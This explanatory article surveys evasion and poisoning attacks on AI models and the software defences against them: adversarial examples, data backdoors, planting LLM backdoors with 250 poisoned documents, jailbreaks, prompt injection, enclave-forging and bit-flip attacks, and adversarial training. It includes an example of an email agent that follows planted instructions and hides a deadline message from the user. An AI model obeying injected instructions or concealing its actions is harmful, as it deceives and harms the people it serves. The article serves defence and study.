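# Software defences against evasion and poisoning of AI models: adversarial training, formal verification and data-integrity checks

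## How evasion and poisoning work

Evasion and poisoning are two central subjects of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI models learn from data and of defences against those attacks. In evasion, an attacker gives a trained model an input crafted to produce a wrong or harmful output. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, so the model is already faulty when it goes into use. Neither attack needs a flaw in the computer, so secure chips and encrypted memory do not stop the hardware from running the model on a malicious input or training it on malicious data.

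Evasion and poisoning are both older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), traces evasion back to studies of spam filters in the mid-2000s, when slight changes of wording were enough to get a message through. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since published a common vocabulary for the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It treats predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as chatbots, and sorts attacks on each by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make a system useless (an availability breakdown), to make it give the outputs the attacker wants (an integrity violation) or to extract private information (a privacy compromise).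 For generative AI the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which someone gets round the developer's restrictions on a system.

### Training and use

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a classifier of road signs, developers collect correctly labelled photographs, run them through the model and compute a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the labels. They then compute the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter, use it to adjust the parameters slightly so that the loss falls, and repeat. In symbols, they look for the parameters Θ that minimise the sum of L(F_Θ(x), z) over all training examples, where x is an input, z its label, F_Θ the model and L the loss. Afterwards they measure accuracy on examples held back from training and put the model into use.

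Large language models learn by the same procedure. Their main task is to predict the next piece of a text, and most of the text comes from the public web. Developers then train the model on selected examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, in a shorter stage called fine-tuning.

This procedure does not test the model on inputs that nobody would produce by accident, which is the gap that evasion exploits. It also does not check who wrote the examples, which allows poisoning.

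### Evasion with small changes

Training holds the inputs fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss. An evasion attacker can do the reverse, holding the parameters fixed and changing the input to raise the loss. The result is an adversarial example, an input x + δ that the model gets wrong even though it gets the ordinary input x right. The size of the change δ is at most ε, called the perturbation budget.

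How much change a budget of ε allows depends on the norm used to measure δ. In the max norm (ℓ∞), the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε. In the ℓ2 norm, the size of δ is the straight-line length of all the changes taken together, so the same ε allows a much smaller alteration.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that hardly perceptible changes to an image could make deep classifiers fail, and that the same change often fooled a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step method that moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In their best-known example, they altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looks the same to a person. The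 change, ε = 0.007 in the max norm, is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, but it switched the classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total therefore moves further the more pixels there are, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, it moves 784 times as far as it would if the attacker shifted only one pixel with a weight of average size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks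 behave linearly enough to be affected in the same way.

They also tested a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its clean accuracy, the share of right answers on ordinary images, was 98.4%. Its robust accuracy, the share of right answers on images the attack had altered within ε = 0.25 (with pixel values running from 0 to 1), was 1%. The one-step attack is the strongest possible within the budget against this linear model, so the 1% is exact. Against a deep network, the same attack would give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may find more errors. Tekeste and colleagues advise researchers to report both accuracies, under equal budgets.

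Researchers use the small budget more because it makes measurement convenient than because it describes what attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything.

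### Evasion of language models

Attacks on language models seldom come with a meaningful ε, because text has no pixels to adjust slightly and changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work because safety training covered fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that censored a forbidden term in plain English but gave the harmful information when the term was drawn in typed characters.

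In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page, and these divert the model from the user's task. The NIST taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which users themselves override an application's instructions. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and data together as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues liken this weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

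The danger grows when the model is an agent, meaning it can act through tools such as an email account. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The inbox includes a fake marketing email that contains instructions. The assistant follows them, marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The summary looks plausible, so the user has no reason to look further.

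### Poisoning

Some poisoning attacks aim to lower the trained model's overall accuracy. Attackers have done this to spam filters by sending spam full of words common in legitimate mail, so that the retrained filter blocks real messages. These attacks are fairly easy to notice because the ordinary performance figures drop.

A targeted attack tries to make the model fail on one input or a small group of inputs without changing its behaviour on the rest. An attacker who controls the labels only needs to add several training examples that resemble the target and carry the wrong label, because the model learns the error from them.

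A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In the standard small example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the trigger for a classifier of handwritten digits was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. The researchers copied some of the training images, brightened that pixel in each copy, and relabelled every copied digit as the next one up, so that a 3 with the pixel was labelled "4". They then trained the network on the enlarged set without changing its architecture.

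The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data. On images with the trigger pixel, it gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. Training to lower the loss should produce this result, because the network fits the poisoned examples by learning a rule about the pixel, and that rule does not raise the loss on images where the pixel is dark. Testing on held-back clean data cannot reveal the backdoor, because none of those images contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues repeated the attack on road signs, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note, and their networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

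In the digit experiment, the attack still worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, which is a large share for an outsider to supply. Language models can be poisoned with a far smaller share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included a few documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

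The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data, so a huge training set can't be relied on to dilute the poison. Gibberish is a mild harm, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with current frontier models. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their proportion.

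### What the attacker controls and knows

The attacks make different demands. The table follows the capabilities in the NIST taxonomy.

| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker needs to control |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion of a classifier | Use | The input |
| Jailbreak | Use | Their own prompts |
| Prompt injection | Use | Something the model will read, such as an email or web page |
| Poisoning to lower accuracy or hit a target | Training | Some training data, with or without its labels |
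| Backdoor through data | Training, then use | Some training data, and later an input that carries the trigger |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply | The model's parameters, or updates to them |

Attackers often gain control over training through the supply chain, the outside parties who provide data, code and ready-made models. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Ready-made models carry a similar risk. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American road signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in weakened form, and the new classifier scored 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

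A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Keeping the parameters secret gives limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker can also build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use those inputs against the real target.

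Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century. They call it Kerckhoffs's principle, under which a system should stay safe even if everything about it except the key is public. The rule also applies to AI because designs leak, researchers publish them, and a patient attacker can infer a good deal from a defence's responses. A defence that depends on secrecy may therefore fail without warning.

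An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and designs the attack to defeat it, while a static test runs a fixed set of known attacks whatever the defence. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often, and researchers have often broken published defences that had looked strong in static tests. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the difference for an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest known prompt injection succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers then developed new attacks against that model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside, where the best attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

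### Reading an attack success rate

Such tests usually measure the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of single attempts that work or the share of targets compromised within a stated number of attempts. The second rate is more relevant when an attacker can easily retry, and it can be much higher. CAISI tried five harmful tasks once each and found an average success rate of 57%, which rose to 80% when it repeated each attack 25 times.

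If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 0.5% chance per attempt would become about 39% within 100 attempts and 92% within 500. Real attempts do not all have the same chance of success. For CAISI's 57% rate, the formula predicts near certainty after 25 attempts, but the measured figure was 80% because the average included both tasks on which the attack usually worked and tasks on which it seldom did.

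The measured success rate of attacks also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models, most of them from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, submitted about 68,000 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is roughly 3% of attempts but 13% of submissions. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model was successfully attacked at least once.

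Some of the contest's rules lower the measured rate of successful attacks, while others raise it. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it in its final answer, which lowers the rate. But attackers could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and few real attackers would know as much. They also had some of the advantages of an adaptive attacker, since they could watch a model's responses and revise their attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

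## What hardware protection covers and what it leaves open

Companies often run their models on rented servers, and whoever controls a server can normally read everything in its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware features meant to prevent this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide, assumes three parties who do not trust one another: the owner of the model, the user who sends it data, and the provider of the servers. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are not yet fast enough for large models, so the model has to work on unencrypted data, and the hardware has to keep that data secret while the model is using it.

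### From power-on to a protected answer

Protection begins when the server starts. In secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the digital signature on the next piece before running it, and the machine stops if the signature is missing or wrong. Measured boot, which often runs alongside secure boot, records what loads but doesn't block it. It computes a hash of each piece, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and stores it in a security chip so that others can check it later.

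The AI program then starts in a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave. The processor isolates the enclave from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the software a cloud provider uses to run its customers' virtual machines. The processor also encrypts the enclave's data when writing it to memory, decrypts it when reading it back, and disables the debugging tools that would let an operator watch the program. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main versions for servers.

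At this point the model's weights (its learned parameters) are still encrypted in storage. To get the key, the enclave must go through attestation. The hardware signs a report containing a measurement (a hash) of the running program and a new public key. The enclave sends this report to a key server, which checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved program. If they match, the server encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can read it. Users can check the same kind of report before they send a prompt, and encrypt the prompt for that enclave alone. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic and need protection too. NVIDIA's H100 has its own enclave, which exchanges encrypted data with the one on the main processor.

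With these steps in place, a thief who copies the storage gets only encrypted weights, and an operator who dumps the memory gets encrypted data. The key server refuses a tampered program because its measurement is different. The remaining gaps are mostly administrative. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account may be able to edit the key server's policy and grant themselves access. An attacker who compromises the computer that builds the approved program can hide malicious code in it before anyone measures it. Reproducible builds reduce the second risk, because each party can compile the published source code and compare the result.

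### Two attacks on a fully protected machine

Suppose all of this works perfectly, and a company uses it to train a language model on text from the web. An attacker has published 250 poisoned documents, as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. The boot signatures are valid and the training program is the approved one, so the key server releases the key to the dataset. The enclave decrypts the poisoned documents along with the rest, and the program adjusts the parameters to fit them, as it should. The hardware then signs an accurate report that the approved program ran. A hash of the dataset in the report would also be correct, because the poison was already in the data when the company computed the hash.

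Attestation may reveal even less once the model is in use. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave runs a loader that works with many models. The loader's measurement is therefore the same whether the weights it loads are clean or backdoored, and tying the attestation report to a specific model takes an extra step.

In the second attack, a customer sends an adversarial example to an image classifier. The file is a valid image of the right size, and it arrives over an encrypted connection. The enclave decrypts it, the GPU runs the classifier on it with the correct weights, and the enclave encrypts the resulting label and sends it back. The label is wrong, although no component has malfunctioned. A prompt injection would pass through the same way.

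An ordinary software exploit might use a badly formed file to trigger a bug in the enclave program and take over the enclave, but programmers can fix the bug and reject such files. Evasion uses adversarial examples, which are correctly formatted, so the program cannot catch them with a format check. Encryption can also make defence harder, because if users encrypt their prompts all the way to the enclave, the provider cannot look for attacks in the traffic and has to run any filter inside the enclave.

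Both cases support the view that hardware can establish which computation ran and who could see it, but not whether its inputs were trustworthy. That depends on what the documents or images mean, and a signature is just as valid on a false document as on a true one. If a company puts a data screen or an input filter inside the enclave, attestation will prove that it ran, but not that it is good enough to catch the attack. Evasion and poisoning therefore require software defences even on perfect hardware.

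### When the enclave fails

Every software defence relies in turn on the machine to run it faithfully. An operator who can forge an attestation report could remove the service's filter while users believe it is still there, or could obtain the key to the weights. In 2025 several research teams showed that someone with access to the server can forge these reports cheaply.

The attacks exploit a compromise in the design of server enclaves. Early enclaves on personal computers protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, while those on servers cover up to a terabyte. To reach that size, manufacturers gave up some older protections. The same data written to the same address now always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who can watch the traffic can recognise repeated values and work out what they are. The processor also can't check whether the encrypted data it reads back is the latest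 version.

The attacker watches or alters this traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. In 2025 KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack developed with the University of Birmingham that used an interposer costing less than 50 euros to extract data from servers protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. It worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, made public that October, extended such attacks to DDR5, which the newest servers use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their setup for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They extracted the key that a fully trusted Intel machine uses to prove its identity, and could then sign reports for programs running with no protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them pass the check while running GPU workloads outside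 any enclave.

The equipment has since become smaller. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a DDR5 interposer from $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes. It drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel's TDX, the team used it to give a backdoored virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. The hardware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

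Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix for the same reason. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees. His *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to guard against, since they are sold on the promise that customers need not trust the cloud provider. Vendor marketing supports his argument, as RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one vendor's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access. The danger depends on who holds the machine. A large provider with guarded data centres mainly has to worry about rogue staff and tampered deliveries. In an open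 network that anyone can join with their own server, an attestation report alone gives little assurance, and Chuang and colleagues say that some such networks have begun to verify where their machines are.

Some recent attacks do not require physical access to the hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, in which the attacker diverts part of the chip's start-up procedure to a graphics card they control. The checks then pass even though important memory protections remain uninitialised. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor the team tested, and also allowed a malicious virtual machine to present a harmless one's measurement. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, but SEV-SNP is meant to protect against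 an attacker with that control. AMD has listed a firmware fix and planned to send server makers the update in December.

Genuine attestation reports can also mislead users. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that links attestation to an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a user verify a legitimate server and then receive the user's data on a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

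### Flipped bits in a model's weights

Memory faults can also change the model itself. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The program can do this without permission to write to those rows, which may belong to another customer.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000, in *GPUHammer*. They could flip only eight bits in the four memory banks they tested. They placed the weights of five standard image classifiers over four of those bits, one at a time, and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. One flipped bit cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, about what guessing would score. Across the five models, average accuracy fell from 71.26% to 0.08%.

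The damage depends on which bit flips. These models stored each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Turning the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the sums it enters. Two of the four bits were in that position. Flipping the other two, which were in the fraction, changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02 percentage points. The headline figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each flipping a bit in a different weight, though eight attempts were usually enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy.

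The attack worked only if attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, the victim used a memory manager that reuses freed memory immediately, and error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, was off. Turning ECC on stopped the attack, but it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced available memory by about 6.5%.

ECC was only a temporary answer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more intense access pattern that produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC off. Some flips were too close together for ECC to correct. With ECC on, an A6000 had roughly one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which forced a reset, and the team also used such errors to take control of the host computer. They found no flips on the newer cards they tested, or on those with HBM, the stacked memory in large data-centre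 processors. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode also gives each GPU to a single customer, which rules out this kind of tampering by another tenant. For now, the risk falls mainly on shared workstation cards.

Researchers have proposed software checks that test for altered weights while a model is running. The simplest computes a checksum of the weights when the model loads and recomputes it at intervals. It should detect the flips that ruined ResNet50, but the model may give wrong answers between a flip and the next check. A range check takes less computation and would detect a weight of 655 among weights below 1, but it would miss a subtle change.

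Neither check covers the rest of the GPU's memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips on a card without ECC to gain access to all of its memory, then altered a single branch in an NVIDIA code library. Models that had scored up to 80% dropped to 0%, though their weights were unchanged. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) points to another gap, the cache where a language model keeps intermediate results for text it has already read. The program fills this cache as it runs, so a checksum taken when the model was loaded cannot cover it. A checksum also cannot reveal a backdoor planted in training, because the backdoored weights will still match it.

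### The case for spending the money elsewhere

Even if all of this is true, software defences may not be the best use of a security budget. In tests by CAISI and by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers who could adapt got past every model they tried. Isolation and limited privileges keep working after a model has been fooled, because an agent that has no access to a bank account cannot empty it, whatever instructions it reads.

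Hardware makers give similar advice about their own products. In guidance relayed by OSG (2026), a research-computing network, NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with limits on which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, and reviewing which users share a card. It warns against treating ECC as a complete solution.

The argument is strong for agents, because most of the harm comes from what they are able to do. It is much weaker when the model's answer is the product. A malware detector that passes a malicious file has already failed, and removing its privileges would not have helped. Isolation also leaves any backdoor in the model, where it could cause harm if someone later gives the model more to do. A sensible budget would therefore start with permissions for an agent, but put more into the model and its data for a classifier.

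### What hardware adds against poisoning

Hardware has some value against poisoning even though it cannot recognise a poisoned document. If a developer trains inside an enclave, the signed report can tie the finished model to a specific program, its settings and a hash of the dataset. An operator then cannot swap examples or edit the weights partway through undetected. If a dataset is later found to be poisoned, the developer knows which models to retrain. Tools for this are at an early stage. RAND lists AICert, a tool for verifiable training, but warns that as of August 2025 it was in development and unfit for production use.

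The benefit is larger in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them. Normally, a dishonest participant can skip the training and send whatever numbers would do the most damage. In confidential federated learning, participants train inside enclaves, and the server accepts only updates that come with an attestation that the approved program produced them. That program can also cap the size of an update. An attacker can then only poison their own data, which is a weaker attack. An enclave on the central server can also inspect and combine the updates without revealing them to the server's operator.

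Each participant keeps the machine on its own premises, where nobody would stop the participant from fitting an interposer. Attestation therefore makes cheating harder but still possible for a participant with some skill and an interposer, which now costs hundreds of dollars.

The table sets the main threats against each layer of protection.

| Threat | Secure boot and attestation | Memory encryption and isolation | Software and procedures |
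|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Release the key only to the approved program | Hide the weights during use | Control who can edit the key policy |
| Tampered program | Block or reveal it | Protect the program while it runs | Audit the code and reproduce the build |
| Operator with physical access | Forgeable on current servers | Breakable with a cheap interposer | Verify where the machine is |
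| Bit flips on a shared GPU | No help | Reserve the GPU for one customer; ECC helps in part | Check the weights, though not library code or caches |
| Poisoned training data | Record which data and program went in | No help | Check sources, screen data, inspect the model |
| Adversarial example or prompt injection | No help | No help | Train for robustness, filter inputs, limit privileges |

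## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Adversarial training is the most direct software defence against evasion. Developers attack the model during training and adjust its parameters so that it also gives the right answer on the attacked inputs. Researchers have tested the method most thoroughly on image classifiers, where the perturbation budget ε has a clear meaning as a limit on small changes to the pixels.

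Most measurements use three public sets of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 contains images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard budget for CIFAR is ε = 8/255 in the max norm, which means an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes this small are hard to see.

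### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the training examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a stricter goal, which is a low loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make. In symbols, they look for

min_Θ E_(x,z) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(F_Θ(x + δ), z) ]

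For an image x with label z, the inner maximisation finds the change δ within the budget that raises the loss L the most, which is the evasion attacker's problem. The outer minimisation then finds the parameters Θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over all examples, where E denotes the average. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

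Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust. If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no change within the budget could fool the model on that image. But the loss of a deep network has many local peaks, and an attack reaches only one of them, so another change within the budget may raise the loss more than any change used in training.

### Projected gradient descent

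Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst case with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). One round of training goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back: return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range.
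4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Keep the original, correct label, and adjust the model's parameters so that the loss on the altered image falls.

Steps 2 and 3 together are x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(F_Θ(x_t), z))), where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, the team took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8. A pixel with the value 100 could end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start put it at 105 and its gradient stayed positive, it would go to 107 and then 109, and the projection would cut it back to 108. A later step might lower it again, because changes to the other pixels also change the gradient.

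Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the gradient at the exact worst-case image can be used to reduce the worst-case loss, even though the worst case changes whenever the parameters do. This supports step 5, although real networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. In the experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

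Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD finds high enough peaks in the loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no outliers. The team conjectured from this that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They could not rule out an isolated higher peak that gradients seldom lead to.

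The attack takes a lot of computation because every step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary one. The trained model runs as fast as any other of its size, but it may have to be larger than an ordinary classifier. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes because it has to put the whole region within ε of each image on the right side, not just the image itself. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image.

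### Why weaker attacks don't work in training

Adversarial examples exploit the errors of one model with one set of parameters. A developer could avoid most of the computation in adversarial training by generating them once, against an ordinary model, and adding them to the training set, but the new model would learn to classify those examples and misclassify others that the training set doesn't include.

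Mądry and colleagues' tests of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show that adversarial examples made against other networks can greatly understate its weaknesses. The network's accuracy on clean images was 87.3%. Its accuracy was 86.0% on adversarial examples made against an ordinarily trained copy, 64.2% on examples made against a second adversarially trained copy, and 45.8% when the attacker ran 20 steps of PGD on the network itself.

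A one-step attack inside the training loop takes little compute and always targets the current network, but it works poorly when ε is large. Goodfellow and colleagues' method uses only the gradient at the original image, which is enough when the loss rises almost linearly, as it does for a small ε. Over a larger range the loss curves, and the attack produces only a narrow set of changes, which the network can learn to handle without becoming robust to others. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at a large ε had no resistance to PGD and also did poorly on clean images.

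Later researchers have made one-step training work better, partly by starting from a random point. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, two models from this line of work have about 43% and 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' entry. One-step training remains less dependable than multi-step training. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists "catastrophic overfitting" among the method's four main problems. In this failure, the model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attacks it trains on.

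### Trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy

A classifier under attack makes two kinds of error. It gets some images wrong before anyone has touched them, and it gets others right but only narrowly, so that a change within ε pushes them over the boundary. TRADES, a training loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has a separate term for each:

L(F_Θ(x), z) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL(F_Θ(x), F_Θ(x + δ))

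The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how much the model's class probabilities shift when the image changes. This term does not use the label, so it rewards consistent predictions whether or not they are correct.

The number β sets the relative weight of the two terms. At β = 0 the loss is that of ordinary training. A larger β gives more weight to steadiness but usually lowers clean accuracy. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) treat TRADES as one of a family of such weighted losses, which also includes Mądry and colleagues' objective. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with β = 5.

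Two RobustBench entries with the same network architecture illustrate the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' method has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, while TRADES has 84.92% and 53.08%. TRADES was about 2 percentage points less accurate on clean images and 9 points more accurate under attack, though other differences in training may account for some of that.

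### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

To compare models fairly, researchers need to test them all with the same strong attack. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including improved versions of PGD and a black-box attack that uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so researchers can't weaken the test by choosing them badly.

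In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They generally exclude models that add randomness, block gradients or run an optimisation while classifying, because these features tend to make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the model more robust. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, because developers may tune new defences to AutoAttack, and record the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

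Which model ranks as the most robust can depend on the attack used to test it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of 186 models from the leaderboard, ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. MeanSparse takes the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, the addition seemed to raise robust accuracy by about 1.6 points. When an adaptive attack replaced the operation with an approximation that lets gradients through, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the addition.

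RobustBench therefore ranks the unmodified network first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. No newer model had overtaken it by April 2026, and Bunzel notes that the most recent entry dates from 2024. Someone may have built a better model without submitting it. MeanSparse also lost first place on the other three tracks that Bunzel examined because of adaptive attacks.

The leading model's robust accuracy of 73.71% is much higher than that of the ordinary classifier at the bottom of the leaderboard, which scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. But an attacker who knows the leading model's parameters can still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

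### The cost in clean accuracy

Research papers usually compare a robust model with earlier robust models, which doesn't show how much performance a user gives up by choosing a robust model over an ordinary one. Bunzel measured this loss by comparing robust models with the best ordinary model on the same dataset. Bunzel also compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture, which comes closer to measuring the effect of adversarial training itself.

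In the table, the leading models come from RobustBench and Croce and colleagues, and the gaps, in percentage points of clean accuracy, from Bunzel.

| Track | Leading model: clean / robust accuracy | Average gap to best ordinary model | The same gap for the ten most robust models | Average gap at matched architecture (exact matches only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm, ε = 8/255 | 93.7% / 73.7% | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.6 (7.9) |
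| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 norm, ε = 0.5 | 95.5% / 85.0% | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 (4.0) |
| CIFAR-100, max norm, ε = 8/255 | 75.2% / 42.7% | 29.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 (14.0) |
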